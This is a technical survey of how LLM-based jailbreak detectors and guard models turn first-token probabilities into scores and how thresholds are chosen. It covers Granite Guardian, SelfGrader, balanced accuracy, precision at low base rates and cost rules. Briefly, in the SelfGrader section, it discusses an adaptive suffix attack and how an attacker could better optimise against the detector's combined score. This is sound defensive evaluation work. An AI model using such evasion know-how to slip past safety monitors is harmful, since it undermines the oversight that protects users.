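Another way to get a graded answer is to ask the model for one. A commenter on the same post asked ChatGPT for its confidence as a percentage, and the results became unstable. The outputs were 90% no, then 100% yes, then 100% no with an explanation that clearly meant yes.

When a model states a confidence such as "90%", it generates the number as text, usually with some randomness, so two runs can produce different numbers. The stated number also need not match the probability that the model gave to "no". The probability of "no" as the first token involves no random choice, so the same model with the same input gives the same value every time, apart from small numerical differences between machines. If a judge gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, its written answer will vary between runs, but the score will always be 0.5.

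### The two-token score

The simplest score of this kind compares two tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary:

score = p(yes) ÷ (p(yes) + p(no))

Softmax divides exp(logit of yes) and exp(logit of no) by the same sum, so that sum cancels. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(logit of yes) then leaves

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(logit of yes − logit of no)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the two logits. If "yes" has a logit of 10 and "no" has a logit of 9, the gap is 1 and the score is 0.731, whatever the other logits are. The same formula converts any threshold t into a gap, ln(t ÷ (1 − t)):

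| Threshold on the score | Same threshold on the logit gap |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 |

Temperature complicates these scores less than it did FJD. Dividing both logits by a temperature divides the gap between them by the same number, which moves the scores towards or away from 0.5 without changing the ranking of prompts. The AUC therefore stays the same, but any threshold other than 0.5 has to be adjusted.

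The cancellation also hides how likely the judge is to answer "yes" or "no" at all. A judge that gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.3 produces a score of 0.667, and so does a judge that gives them 0.002 and 0.001 and would almost certainly write something else. A detector can catch the second case by checking the two tokens' total probability.

Guard models use different pairs of words. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, list safe and unsafe, harmful and unharmful, and yes and no, and compute the score the same way for each pair. They tested whether these scores are calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 30% of the prompts with a score of 0.3 are unsafe. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence in its decisions and the share of them that are correct. Each of the six guard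 models they tested on prompts had an average error of between 14 and 29 percentage points over seven benchmarks. Most predictions from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%.

A guard model can classify prompts well even when its scores are poorly calibrated. On a set of adversarial prompts that included GCG and AutoDAN attacks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9 points. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a later comparison of guard models, places Qwen3Guard among the best classifiers but finds its confidence estimates less reliable. So a threshold of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine in ten flagged prompts are harmful, and someone choosing a threshold needs labelled prompts to measure how it performs. When most scores are close to 0 or 1, it is also easier to search for a threshold on the logit gap, where 0.99 and 0.999 are more than two units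 apart.

### Adding up the spellings

A judge can begin its answer with "Yes", "yes" or "Yes" with a space in front, which are usually different tokens. A score that uses only one spelling of each answer leaves out the probability of the others. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of guard models from IBM whose score counts the other spellings too. The models are given the user's message and a definition of the risk, and must answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the message is harmful under that definition. Here "yes" means the prompt should be flagged, whereas in the 2022 evaluator it meant the prompt could go through.

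Granite Guardian's score uses the 20 most probable first tokens. It converts them to lower case, strips the spaces, and adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that contain "yes". It does the same for "no". It then takes the logarithm of each sum and applies softmax to the two logarithms. Since exp(ln a) is just a, the last step is the two-token score again with sums in place of single probabilities:

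score = total for yes ÷ (total for yes + total for no)

The sums can change a decision. Suppose a judge gives these probabilities to its first token:

| Spelling | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalised | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Lower case | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Capitalised, with a leading space | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.47 |

With the capitalised tokens alone, the score is 0.30 ÷ 0.55, or 0.55, and a threshold of 0.5 flags the prompt. With the totals, the score is 0.36 ÷ 0.83, or 0.43, and the detector allows it. The most probable single token is still "Yes", so a judge that always writes its most probable token would answer "Yes" even though the score is below 0.5. Granite Guardian returns both a label taken from the generated token and a probability of risk, and on a prompt like this one the two would conflict. Such conflicts are probably rare for a model trained to begin with exactly "Yes"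 or "No", but a general-purpose judge may well spread its probability over more spellings.

A literal search for tokens that contain "no" also matches "not" and "now". If no form of "no" is among the top 20 tokens, its total is zero and the score is 1 or undefined, depending on how the code treats the logarithm of zero. All such prompts would tie at the top of the scale. Padhi and colleagues mention that the sum can cover the whole vocabulary instead, which would prevent the ties.

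Their benchmark results also show how much is lost when a detector uses only the written answer. They tested guard models on harmful content in prompts and responses, relatively little of it jailbreaks, and took the AUC from the probabilities but the recall and precision from the generated token:

| Guard model | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.782 | 0.747 | 0.614 |
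| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.772 | 0.295 | 0.849 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.826 | 0.607 | 0.857 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.871 | 0.735 | 0.781 |

The first two models rank content about equally well, but Granite Guardian catches two and a half times as much of the harmful content as ShieldGemma. Most of that difference comes from the probability at which each model's written answer switches from no to yes. A lower threshold on ShieldGemma's probabilities would catch more harmful content but also produce more false positives. Padhi and colleagues also asked the models different questions. They asked ShieldGemma only about its policy on dangerous content, and Granite Guardian about harm in general.

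### SelfGrader's scale of grades

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asks the judge for a grade instead of a yes or no. The judge receives a list of harmful categories and example questions with their grades, followed by the user's prompt, and is asked to rate how malicious the prompt is with a number. On a ten-point scale, 0 means completely safe and 9 means actively dangerous. This resembles the unstable percentages from 2022, except that SelfGrader uses the probabilities of all the possible numbers without needing the judge to write one.

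The detector takes the logits of the tokens "0" to "9" at the first position of the answer and applies softmax to those ten alone, with an optional temperature. It then multiplies each grade by its probability and adds up the results:

malicious grade = the sum of grade × p(grade)

With only two grades, 0 and 1, this mean equals p(1) ÷ (p(0) + p(1)), which is the two-token score using digits instead of words. With more than two grades, changing the temperature can again change which of two prompts scores higher.

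A second question asks how benign the prompt is. It runs the other way, so 9 is completely safe. SelfGrader computes the mean grade as before, subtracts it from the top of the scale, and averages the two results:

score = 0.5 × malicious grade + 0.5 × (9 − benign grade)

Take a harmless prompt that looks suspicious, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process, and suppose the judge gives these probabilities:

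| | Grade 2 | Grade 5 | Grade 6 | Grade 7 | Grade 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How malicious? | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 5.5 |
| How benign? | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 6.9 |

The benign grade of 6.9 becomes 9 − 6.9 = 2.1, and the average of 5.5 and 2.1 is 3.8. SelfGrader flags prompts that score above the middle of the scale, here 4.5, so it lets this prompt through. It would have flagged the prompt if it had used only the 5.5 from the first question.

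SelfGrader also trims the distribution before it computes the means. By default it keeps the most probable fifth of the grades, two of the ten, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. In the example, this removes grade 2 from the first row and grade 5 from the second. The means become 6.375 and 7.375, and the score becomes 4.0. The decision is the same, but with a threshold of 3.9, SelfGrader would have flagged the prompt only with trimming.

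Zhang and colleagues' main test used Llama 3 8B as both the judge and the model under attack, with 101 grades. The positive class was all jailbreak attempts, whether or not they would have worked. Without a guardrail, about 10% drew a harmful response, averaged over six attack sets. SelfGrader let 2.5% of the attempts through, and 0.1% both got through and drew a harmful response. WildGuard let through 39% on the same sets when it judged the prompt alone. SelfGrader's FPR was 1.4% on AlpacaEval and 6.3% on OR-Bench, and it flagged none of the 314 maths and coding problems. QGuard, which combines several yes/no questions, blocked every attack but also nearly every benign prompt. SelfGrader's two questions took 0.77 seconds per prompt, whereas FJD adds almost no time.

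More grades meant that fewer attacks got through. These are the shares of attack prompts that passed the detector on Llama 3 8B:

| Number of grades | Hand-written jailbreaks | GCG | Requests in Bengali | Mean of six attack sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.4% | 10.0% | 33.5% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 4.2% | 5.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |
| 101 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 11.8% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 10.5% | 2.2% |

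Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to a finer scale, which is plausible because a judge with two grades has no token for a borderline prompt. But the comparison covers only attack prompts. If a longer scale also raises benign scores relative to the midpoint, some of the gain comes from making the detector stricter, and checking this would require the false positive rates at each scale. The trimming must also have differed between scales, because a fifth of two grades is less than one grade.

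In tests on two Qwen models with 100 grades, the method caught every attack and flagged nothing benign in a set of more than 4,000 prompts. This result is hard to take at face value until another team repeats it.

The test against an attacker who knows the detector also has a gap. Zhang and colleagues searched for a suffix that makes the judge answer "0" and added it to the hand-written jailbreaks, none of which got through. But "0" means safe in the first question and dangerous in the second. A suffix that forced a "0" on both would give a score of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, the midpoint, so the two effects largely cancel. An attacker would do better to optimise the combined score.

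### Why a threshold belongs to one wording and one model

The wording of the question can bias the judge towards one answer before it receives any prompt. *UniGuard* (2026), a study of guard models, measures this bias by giving the guard model an empty string or "N/A" in place of a prompt and recording how much it favours "safe" or "unsafe".

In the simplest case, rewording the question adds a constant to every prompt's logit gap. If the constant is 1, a prompt with a gap of −0.5 moves to 0.5, its two-token score rises from 0.38 to 0.62, and a threshold of 0.5 now flags it. The order of the prompts and the AUC stay the same, and raising the threshold to 0.73 restores every earlier decision. Real rewordings are unlikely to shift every gap equally. A question that mentions hackers may raise the gap a lot for prompts about computers and hardly at all for prompts about cooking, and then no single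 new threshold recovers the old decisions.

The commenter who tried percentages also found that the original evaluator rejected safe prompts. The commenter then replaced "Eliezer Yudkowsky" with "an AI researcher" and dropped the request for an explanation. With these changes, the evaluator accepted the safe prompts the commenter tried, including a request for a poem about a daffodil, and still rejected all the malicious ones. The commenter tested only a handful of prompts and used the same model for both versions.

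Zhang and colleagues added a medical category and matching examples to SelfGrader's questions, as if for a service that must not give medical advice. On Llama 3 8B, the share of MedQA's medical exam questions that it blocked rose from 0.4% to 94.3%, while the FPR on AlpacaEval rose only from 1.36% to 1.40%. With the policy unchanged, removing the examples raised the share of jailbreak attempts that got through from 2.5% to 70%. Zhang and colleagues argue that the digits have no fixed meaning for the judge until examples define them, so the wording and the model's general preference for certain numbers affect the grade.

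The score also depends on how the judged text is worded. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), paraphrasing a response changed guard models' safety scores, and the smaller models were less consistent. Changing the threshold can't remove this variation, because paraphrasing affects each text's score differently.

Changing the judge can matter as much as changing the question. Zhang and colleagues used ten grades for Vicuna 13B because it has single tokens only for the digits 0 to 9. Of 1,000 hand-written jailbreaks, 4.2% got past Llama 3 8B and 55.2% got past Vicuna when both used ten grades and the midpoint as the threshold. Vicuna flagged only 0.4% of AlpacaEval's prompts and 1.6% of OR-Bench's, so a lower threshold might have caught many more attacks at a tolerable FPR. Without the scores, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap a new threshold would close and how much comes from Vicuna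 ranking the prompts badly.

Changing the judge means choosing the threshold again, even if the new judge was trained for safety work. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Vicuna with the guard model from SelfDefend, another jailbreak defence, SelfGrader's average FPR rose from 0.5% to 47%, and it flagged 96% of the coding problems. With GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons before it answers, the average FPR was 5.3%. Anyone who reuses a published threshold therefore needs the same question and examples, answer tokens, temperature, trimming, and version of the judge.

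## Balanced accuracy when jailbreaks are rare

Choosing a threshold, or choosing it again for a new judge, requires a measure of how good the resulting decisions are. Accuracy, the share of all prompts that the detector classifies correctly, can be badly misleading when one class is much larger than the other. Jailbreak test sets often have this imbalance, with several times as many benign prompts as attacks.

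Candogan and colleagues tested SPD on GPT-4 with 40 attack prompts and 200 benign ones. A detector that flagged nothing would be 83% accurate, because it would be right about all 200 benign prompts. The counts below are calculated from the published rates for SPD and two other defences in the same test. SmoothLLM scrambles copies of the prompt, and Self-Defense has the model check its own reply for harm.

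| Detector | Attacks caught (of 40) | Benign prompts flagged (of 200) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 83.3% | 0.50 |
| SmoothLLM (swap) | 19 | 3 | 90.0% | 0.73 |
| Self-Defense | 23 | 2 | 92.1% | 0.78 |
| SPD | 34 | 19 | 89.6% | 0.88 |

SPD has the lowest accuracy of the three real detectors, although SmoothLLM missed more than half of the attacks. Accuracy treats a missed attack and a wrongly flagged benign prompt as equal errors, so SPD's 17 extra false flags outweigh the 11 extra attacks it caught. SPD ranks first on balanced accuracy, where a missed attack lowers the score five times as much as a false flag because there are five times as many benign prompts as attacks. With so few attacks, one more miss would lower SPD's balanced accuracy by 1.25 percentage points.

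### Relation to Youden's J

Balanced accuracy, the mean of TPR and TNR, can also be written as

balanced accuracy = (TPR − FPR + 1) ÷ 2 = (J + 1) ÷ 2

where J = TPR − FPR is Youden's J. The statistic comes from medicine. Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, argued that doctors needed an objective index for tests that separate the sick from the healthy imperfectly. His formula, as *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty* gives it, was one minus the sum of the two error rates. For a jailbreak detector, those are the share of jailbreaks it misses, 1 − TPR, and the share of benign prompts it flags, so the result is again TPR − FPR. Because balanced accuracy is just J moved to a scale from 0 to 1, the two measures always rank detectors in the same order.

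A detector that ignores the prompt and flags a fixed share of its input at random, such as 30%, has a TPR and an FPR equal to that share, so J is 0 and balanced accuracy is 0.5. This includes detectors that flag nothing or everything. A negative J means the detector does worse than chance. When first-token confidence on Vicuna 13B caught 3% of AutoDAN prompts and flagged 95% of benign ones, J was −0.92 and balanced accuracy was 0.04. Reversing every decision would have raised balanced accuracy to 0.96. On a ROC plot, J is the vertical distance of the detector's point above the diagonal, where random detectors lie.

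Suppose a test set has 50 jailbreak prompts and 950 benign ones, and a detector has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10. It catches 40 jailbreaks, misses 10, wrongly flags 95 benign prompts and allows the other 855. Its accuracy is 895 out of 1,000, or 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% it would get by flagging nothing. Its balanced accuracy is (0.80 + 0.90) ÷ 2, or 0.85. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks, is 40 out of 135, or 30%.

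Now suppose someone adds 8,550 benign prompts similar to the first 950. The detector should flag about a tenth of these too, giving 950 false positives among 9,500 benign prompts. The FPR is still 0.10 and the balanced accuracy is still 0.85, but the precision falls to 4% (40 of 990 flagged prompts).

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the ratio of jailbreaks to benign prompts, but it does depend on the mix of prompts within each class. SelfGrader flagged 1.4% of AlpacaEval's prompts and 6.3% of OR-Bench's, so adding OR-Bench prompts to a benign set of AlpacaEval prompts would raise SelfGrader's FPR and lower its balanced accuracy.

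### Detectors that flag too much

When jailbreaks are rare, a detector that allows every prompt can have high accuracy. Testing only on attacks is also misleading, because flagging every prompt then gives a perfect result. QGuard flagged every attack in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but its FPR was nearly 100%, so its balanced accuracy was about 0.5, no better than flagging nothing. They say its many yes/no safety questions make its decisions too conservative, and they leave it out of their comparison of practical guardrails. A balanced accuracy of 0.5 at one threshold doesn't prove that the underlying score is useless, because even a score that separates the classes perfectly gives 0.5 if the threshold flags every prompt.

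The same team removed parts of SelfGrader one at a time on Llama 3 8B. They report pass rates and false positive rates, which convert to balanced accuracy as follows:

| Version of SelfGrader | Attacks let through | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.51% | 1.91% | 0.978 |
| Without the benign question | 1.16% | 29.26% | 0.848 |
| Without the malicious question | 48.47% | 0.17% | 0.757 |
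| Without the graded examples | 70.27% | 0.70% | 0.645 |

The complete version's balanced accuracy is (0.9749 + 0.9809) ÷ 2 = 0.9779. Removing the benign question lowers it by 13 percentage points because the detector then flags 29% of benign prompts. The change would look like an improvement if tested only on attacks, since it more than halves the share that get through. Choosing a different threshold for the shorter version might recover some of the lost balanced accuracy, since removing a question changes the distribution of the scores.

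The 2.51% is an unweighted mean over six attack sets, and the 1.91% FPR matches an unweighted mean over four benign sets. Two of the benign sets contain maths and coding problems, and SelfGrader flagged none of them. Without those two sets, the FPR would be about 3.8% and the balanced accuracy about 0.97. The difference is small here, but an easy benign set can raise a weaker detector's balanced accuracy much more.

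The definition of an error matters more. Zhang and colleagues aim to minimise the sum of the attack success rate and the FPR. Their attack success rate counts only attacks that pass the detector and also draw a harmful response from the model. If it counted every attack that passes the detector, minimising the sum would be the same as maximising balanced accuracy. With no detector, the FPR is zero and Llama 3 8B refuses about 90% of the attacks, so the sum is about 10%. SelfGrader without the benign question has a sum of 29.3%, which makes it look worse than having no detector, although its balanced accuracy is 0.85. Balanced accuracy based on the pass rate excludes the model's own refusals, so it measures the detector alone.

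### The argument from measuring prevalence

The most direct recent case for balanced accuracy comes from a neighbouring problem. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, consider judge models that label other models' replies, for instance to compare how often two models violate a policy. The judge makes mistakes in both directions, so the share of violations it measures is

measured share = TPR × true share + FPR × (1 − true share)

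Any change in the true share changes the measured share by Youden's J (TPR − FPR) times as much. If the true difference between two models is 10 percentage points, a judge with a J of 0.6 measures a difference of 6 points, and a judge with a J of 0 measures none.

They work through an example with 83 violations in 1,000 labelled replies:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 | 47 |
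| Acceptable replies flagged | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Judge B has higher accuracy, precision and F1, but Collot and colleagues consider Judge A the correct choice. That is right for comparing models, because Judge A's J is 0.61 and Judge B's is 0.49. In Collot and colleagues' simulation of 100,000 choices among three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked the models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation drew each judge's TPR and FPR at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing. The advantage may be larger or smaller for judges that people would actually consider.

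The same reasoning applies when a company uses a jailbreak detector to monitor how common jailbreaks are. With a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, the detector flags 10.07% of traffic when one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, and 10.14% when two are. A lower J would make this small change even smaller.

The argument about prevalence doesn't settle how to choose a detector for blocking prompts, which is a different task. If the table described two jailbreak detectors, switching from B to A would catch 16 more jailbreaks and block 64 more benign prompts. Someone would have to decide whether catching one more jailbreak justifies blocking four more benign prompts. Choosing by balanced accuracy already settles this, because maximising J implies a particular ratio between the harms of the two errors, as Smits (2010) pointed out in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*.

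### Precision at a low base rate

The main objection to balanced accuracy is that a detector can score high on it even when almost every prompt it flags is benign. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, and the detector again has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10. Among 100,000 prompts, it catches 80 of the 100 jailbreaks and also flags 9,990 of the 99,900 benign prompts. Only 80 of the 10,070 flagged prompts are jailbreaks, a precision of 0.8%, but the balanced accuracy is still 0.85.

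The general formula is

precision = TPR × base rate ÷ (TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate))

Odds are often easier to work with. The odds that a flagged prompt is a jailbreak are the base-rate odds multiplied by TPR ÷ FPR. Here the base-rate odds are 1 to 999 and TPR ÷ FPR is 8, so the odds for a flagged prompt are 8 to 999.

Precision therefore depends on the ratio of the two rates, while balanced accuracy depends on the difference between them. When the FPR is already low, reducing it further hardly changes the difference but can greatly change the ratio. To reach 50% precision at the same TPR, this detector would have to cut its FPR by a factor of 125, to about 0.08%, which would raise balanced accuracy only from 0.85 to 0.90.

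Detectors with the same balanced accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. *Binary diagnostic tests*, a statistics text, compares a test with a sensitivity (TPR) of 0.9 and a specificity (TNR) of 0.7 to one with the values swapped. Both have a J of 0.6.

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, report a real pair of this kind. Their detector, SALLIE, and a rival named RCS-KCD both score inputs from a model's internal activations instead of its next-token probabilities. The test set contained jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override an application's instructions, in text and in images. On the small open-weight model Phi-3.5, SALLIE had an overall balanced accuracy of 0.875 and RCS-KCD averaged 0.871 over three training runs. On text, the two detectors behaved very differently:

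| Detector | Text jailbreaks caught | Benign text flagged | Precision at one jailbreak per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE | 61% | 0.5% | 11% |
| RCS-KCD | 83% | 32% | 0.3% |

The last column follows from the formula if all other traffic is benign text like that in the test. A service could use RCS-KCD at this threshold only if it could refuse a third of its ordinary users, a problem that the overall balanced accuracies don't show.

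However, precision depends on the share of attacks in real use, which can't be learned from the test set. The share in a test set reflects how many prompts of each kind the researchers collected. Attacks make up 17% of the prompts for GPT-4 and 36% for GPT-4o-mini in Candogan and colleagues' test data, and about 60% of the inputs in Azov and colleagues' test set. Precision computed from any of these sets would apply only to a service with the same share of attacks. The real share may also change from week to week, while the TPR and FPR stay the same as long as the prompts within each class do.

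The reply is a convincing reason not to rank detectors by test-set precision, but precision still matters to a service that has to act on the flags. A report of balanced accuracy should therefore include the TPR and FPR behind it, so that readers can compute precision for their own base rate. If the base rate is uncertain, precision at several plausible base rates is more informative than one figure. The report also needs the number of prompts in each class and separate rates for each source, because a pooled rate can hide a source on which the detector fails. Collot and colleagues make a similar recommendation, and warn that safety teams may care much more about one type of error than the other.

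### Comparison with other measures

The measures below all describe the same detector, with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10. Only the share of jailbreaks changes:

| Share of jailbreaks | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | F1 | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.0% | 0.85 | 88.9% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 89.5% | 0.85 | 29.6% | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 0.1% | 90.0% | 0.85 | 0.8% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

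**F1** leaves out the true negatives, the benign prompts that the detector correctly allows. It also depends on which class counts as positive. In the middle row, F1 is 0.43 for jailbreaks, but it would be 0.94 if benign prompts were the positive class. When attacks outnumber benign prompts, a detector that flags everything can have a high F1. On Azov and colleagues' test set, such a detector would score about 0.76. PIShield, one of the detectors they tested, flagged every benign input and missed some attacks. Its F1 was 0.70, but its balanced accuracy was 0.45, slightly worse than chance. JailGuard had a lower F1 of 0.61 but a higher balanced accuracy of 0.68.

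Some papers avoid the dependence on class sizes by computing F1 from rates instead of counts. Candogan and colleagues define it as

F1 = 2 × TPR ÷ (2 × TPR + (1 − TPR) + FPR)

This is the F1 that the detector would have with equally many attacks and benign prompts. Their GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini results match this definition, but their GPT-4 result matches a calculation from raw counts:

| Model | Attacks / benign prompts | F1 from counts | F1 from rates | Published F1 | Balanced accuracy |
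|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 250 / 900 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 | 40 / 200 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 500 / 900 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

SPD performs almost equally well on all three models when measured by either balanced accuracy or F1 computed from rates. Most of its apparently much worse performance on GPT-4 in the published figures therefore comes from the change of formula.

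**The area under the precision-recall curve** combines precision and TPR over all thresholds. For an uninformative score, precision roughly equals the base rate at every threshold, so the area is about 0.5 with equal classes and about 0.05 when 5% of prompts are jailbreaks. Areas from test sets with different class ratios are therefore not comparable. People often recommend this measure for rare positives because it gives more weight to performance at low false positive rates. *Resolving power* (2023) explains that when two detectors' ROC curves cross, the precision-recall area can rank them differently from AUC, favouring the one that does better at low FPR. The paper also cites 2010 work by Brodersen and colleagues for the drawback that the measured curve is imprecise when the sample is small and imbalanced, as many jailbreak test sets are. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class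 Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rejects the general claim that precision-recall area is better than AUC for imbalanced classes. It also shows that precision-recall area can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more common. For a jailbreak detector, such a subgroup might be prompts in a language that attackers use often.

**The Matthews correlation coefficient** uses all four cells of the table of outcomes. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*, a review of sensors that detect falls, describes it as the geometric mean of J and a quantity named markedness:

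markedness = precision + share of allowed prompts that are benign − 1

Matthews coefficient = √(J × markedness), if both are positive

When 5% of prompts are jailbreaks, the detector in the first table of this comparison has a J of 0.70 and a markedness of 0.285 (0.296 + 0.988 − 1, before rounding). The square root of their product is 0.45.

In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) argue that accuracy and F1 can be inflated on imbalanced data, while the MCC is high only if a classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) extended the argument to balanced accuracy and J in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. Their case is strongest when the test data have the same class ratio as real traffic, because the MCC then reflects the poor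 precision that balanced accuracy misses. If researchers assembled the test set from attack collections, the MCC partly depends on how many attacks they included. In the table, the detector's MCC falls from 0.70 to 0.07 even though its TPR and FPR stay the same.

**The TPR at a fixed low FPR** describes the part of the ROC curve that matters most when jailbreaks are rare, and it doesn't depend on the class ratio. MULI, which scores the first token of the reply, shows how far it can diverge from balanced accuracy. The table combines Hu and colleagues' results on ToxicChat with a hypothetical base rate of one toxic prompt per 1,000:

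| FPR | TPR | Balanced accuracy | False flags per 100,000 prompts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.3% | 0.94 | 9,990 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 81.2% | 0.90 | 999 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 42.5% | 0.71 | 100 | 30% |
| 0.01% | 24.0% | 0.62 | 10 | 71% |

Balanced accuracy is highest in the first row, even though 99% of the flags there would be wrong. It is lowest in the last row, where most flags would be right but the detector would miss three quarters of the toxic prompts. The last row is the least certain, because the test set was too small to measure an FPR of 0.01%.

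## Rules for choosing the threshold

MULI computes the same score whether it runs at an FPR of 10% or 0.01%, and only the threshold differs. The right method for choosing that threshold depends on whether the person choosing it has labelled jailbreak and benign prompts, a sample of benign prompts alone, an estimate of how much harm each type of error does, or only the detector's default.

### Searching for the highest balanced accuracy

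With labelled jailbreak and benign prompts, a short search finds the threshold that gives the highest balanced accuracy on that tuning set:

1. Score every prompt and sort the scores.
2. List the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring scores, plus one value below the lowest score and one above the highest.
3. Compute the TPR and FPR at each of these candidates.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest balanced accuracy.

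Two thresholds in the same gap between scores flag the same prompts, so one candidate per gap is enough. A tuning set of n prompts needs at most n + 1 candidates.

Suppose the score is first-token confidence, so the detector flags low values. Four jailbreak prompts score 0.35, 0.48, 0.55 and 0.81. Eight benign prompts score 0.52, 0.74, 0.79, 0.86, 0.90, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.98. The search gives these results:

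| Threshold | Jailbreaks flagged (of 4) | Benign prompts flagged (of 8) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.415 | 1 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.535 | 2 | 1 | 0.6875 |
| 0.645 | 3 | 1 | **0.8125** |
| 0.765 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 3 | 0.6875 |
| 0.835 | 4 | 3 | **0.8125** |
| 0.88 | 4 | 4 | 0.75 |

Flagging one more jailbreak raises balanced accuracy by 0.125, and flagging one more benign prompt lowers it by 0.0625. Above 0.88, only benign prompts are left to flag, so balanced accuracy falls steadily to 0.5.

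The thresholds 0.645 (12.5% FPR) and 0.835 (37.5% FPR) tie. A program that keeps the first maximum it finds would return 0.645 if it scans upwards and 0.835 if it scans downwards. The search therefore needs an explicit tie-break, and the lower FPR is usually the sensible choice when most traffic is benign. With 100 jailbreaks among 100,000 prompts, moving from 0.645 to 0.835 would catch 25 more jailbreaks and flag 24,975 more benign prompts, if the rates stayed the same.

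Setting the threshold at the midpoint of a gap is a convention, and the midpoint depends on the scale of the score. Suppose the two-token scores on either side of the gap are 0.99 and 0.999. Their midpoint is 0.9945, but the midpoint of the corresponding logit differences converts back to about 0.9968. Both thresholds split the tuning set in the same way, but a new prompt with a score of 0.996 would fall above the first and below the second.

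### Weighing misses against false alarms

The tie-break above relied on a judgement about costs, which a rule can state openly. Flagging a prompt costs something if the prompt is benign, and allowing it costs something if it is a jailbreak. For prompts with a given score,

expected cost of flagging = share that are benign × cost of a false alarm

expected cost of allowing = share that are jailbreaks × cost of a miss

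These shares depend on the base rate and on the likelihood ratio, which is how common the score is among jailbreaks divided by how common it is among benign prompts. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a prompt with this score is a jailbreak are

likelihood ratio × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

Flagging is cheaper when these odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Rearranging gives the cost rule, which is to flag a prompt when

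likelihood ratio > ((1 − base rate) × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (base rate × cost of a miss)

If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio threshold is 0.999 ÷ (0.001 × 20), or about 50. The detector should flag a prompt only if its score is at least 50 times as common among jailbreaks as among benign prompts.

*Fundamental Laws of Binary Classification* (2022) gives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have a cost. This matters if a human reviews every flag, because correct flags also take the reviewer's time. The formula then subtracts the cost of a correct flag from the cost of a miss, and the cost of correctly allowing a prompt from the cost of a false alarm. The paper also notes that the likelihood ratio is computed separately from the right-hand side. A service can therefore revise its costs or base rate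 without rescoring any prompts.

Maximising balanced accuracy is a special case of this rule. When the threshold moves to include one more score, the TPR rises by that score's frequency among jailbreaks, and the FPR rises by its frequency among benign prompts. TPR minus FPR improves as long as the likelihood ratio is above 1. The right-hand side of the cost rule must then equal 1, which means that

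cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm = (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

Maximising balanced accuracy gives one missed jailbreak the same weight as 999 false alarms when one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak. The ratio falls to 19 when 5% of prompts are jailbreaks, and to 1 when half are. A ratio of 999 may be reasonable for a prompt that would get real help with a weapon, but it is hard to defend for one that would get a rude poem.

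In the toy tuning set, the cost ratio also breaks the tie. At a base rate of one in 1,000, these are the thresholds with the lowest expected cost:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 499.5 | 0.50 | 50% | 0% |
| 499.5 to 999 | 0.645 | 75% | 12.5% |
| Above 999 | 0.835 | 100% | 37.5% |

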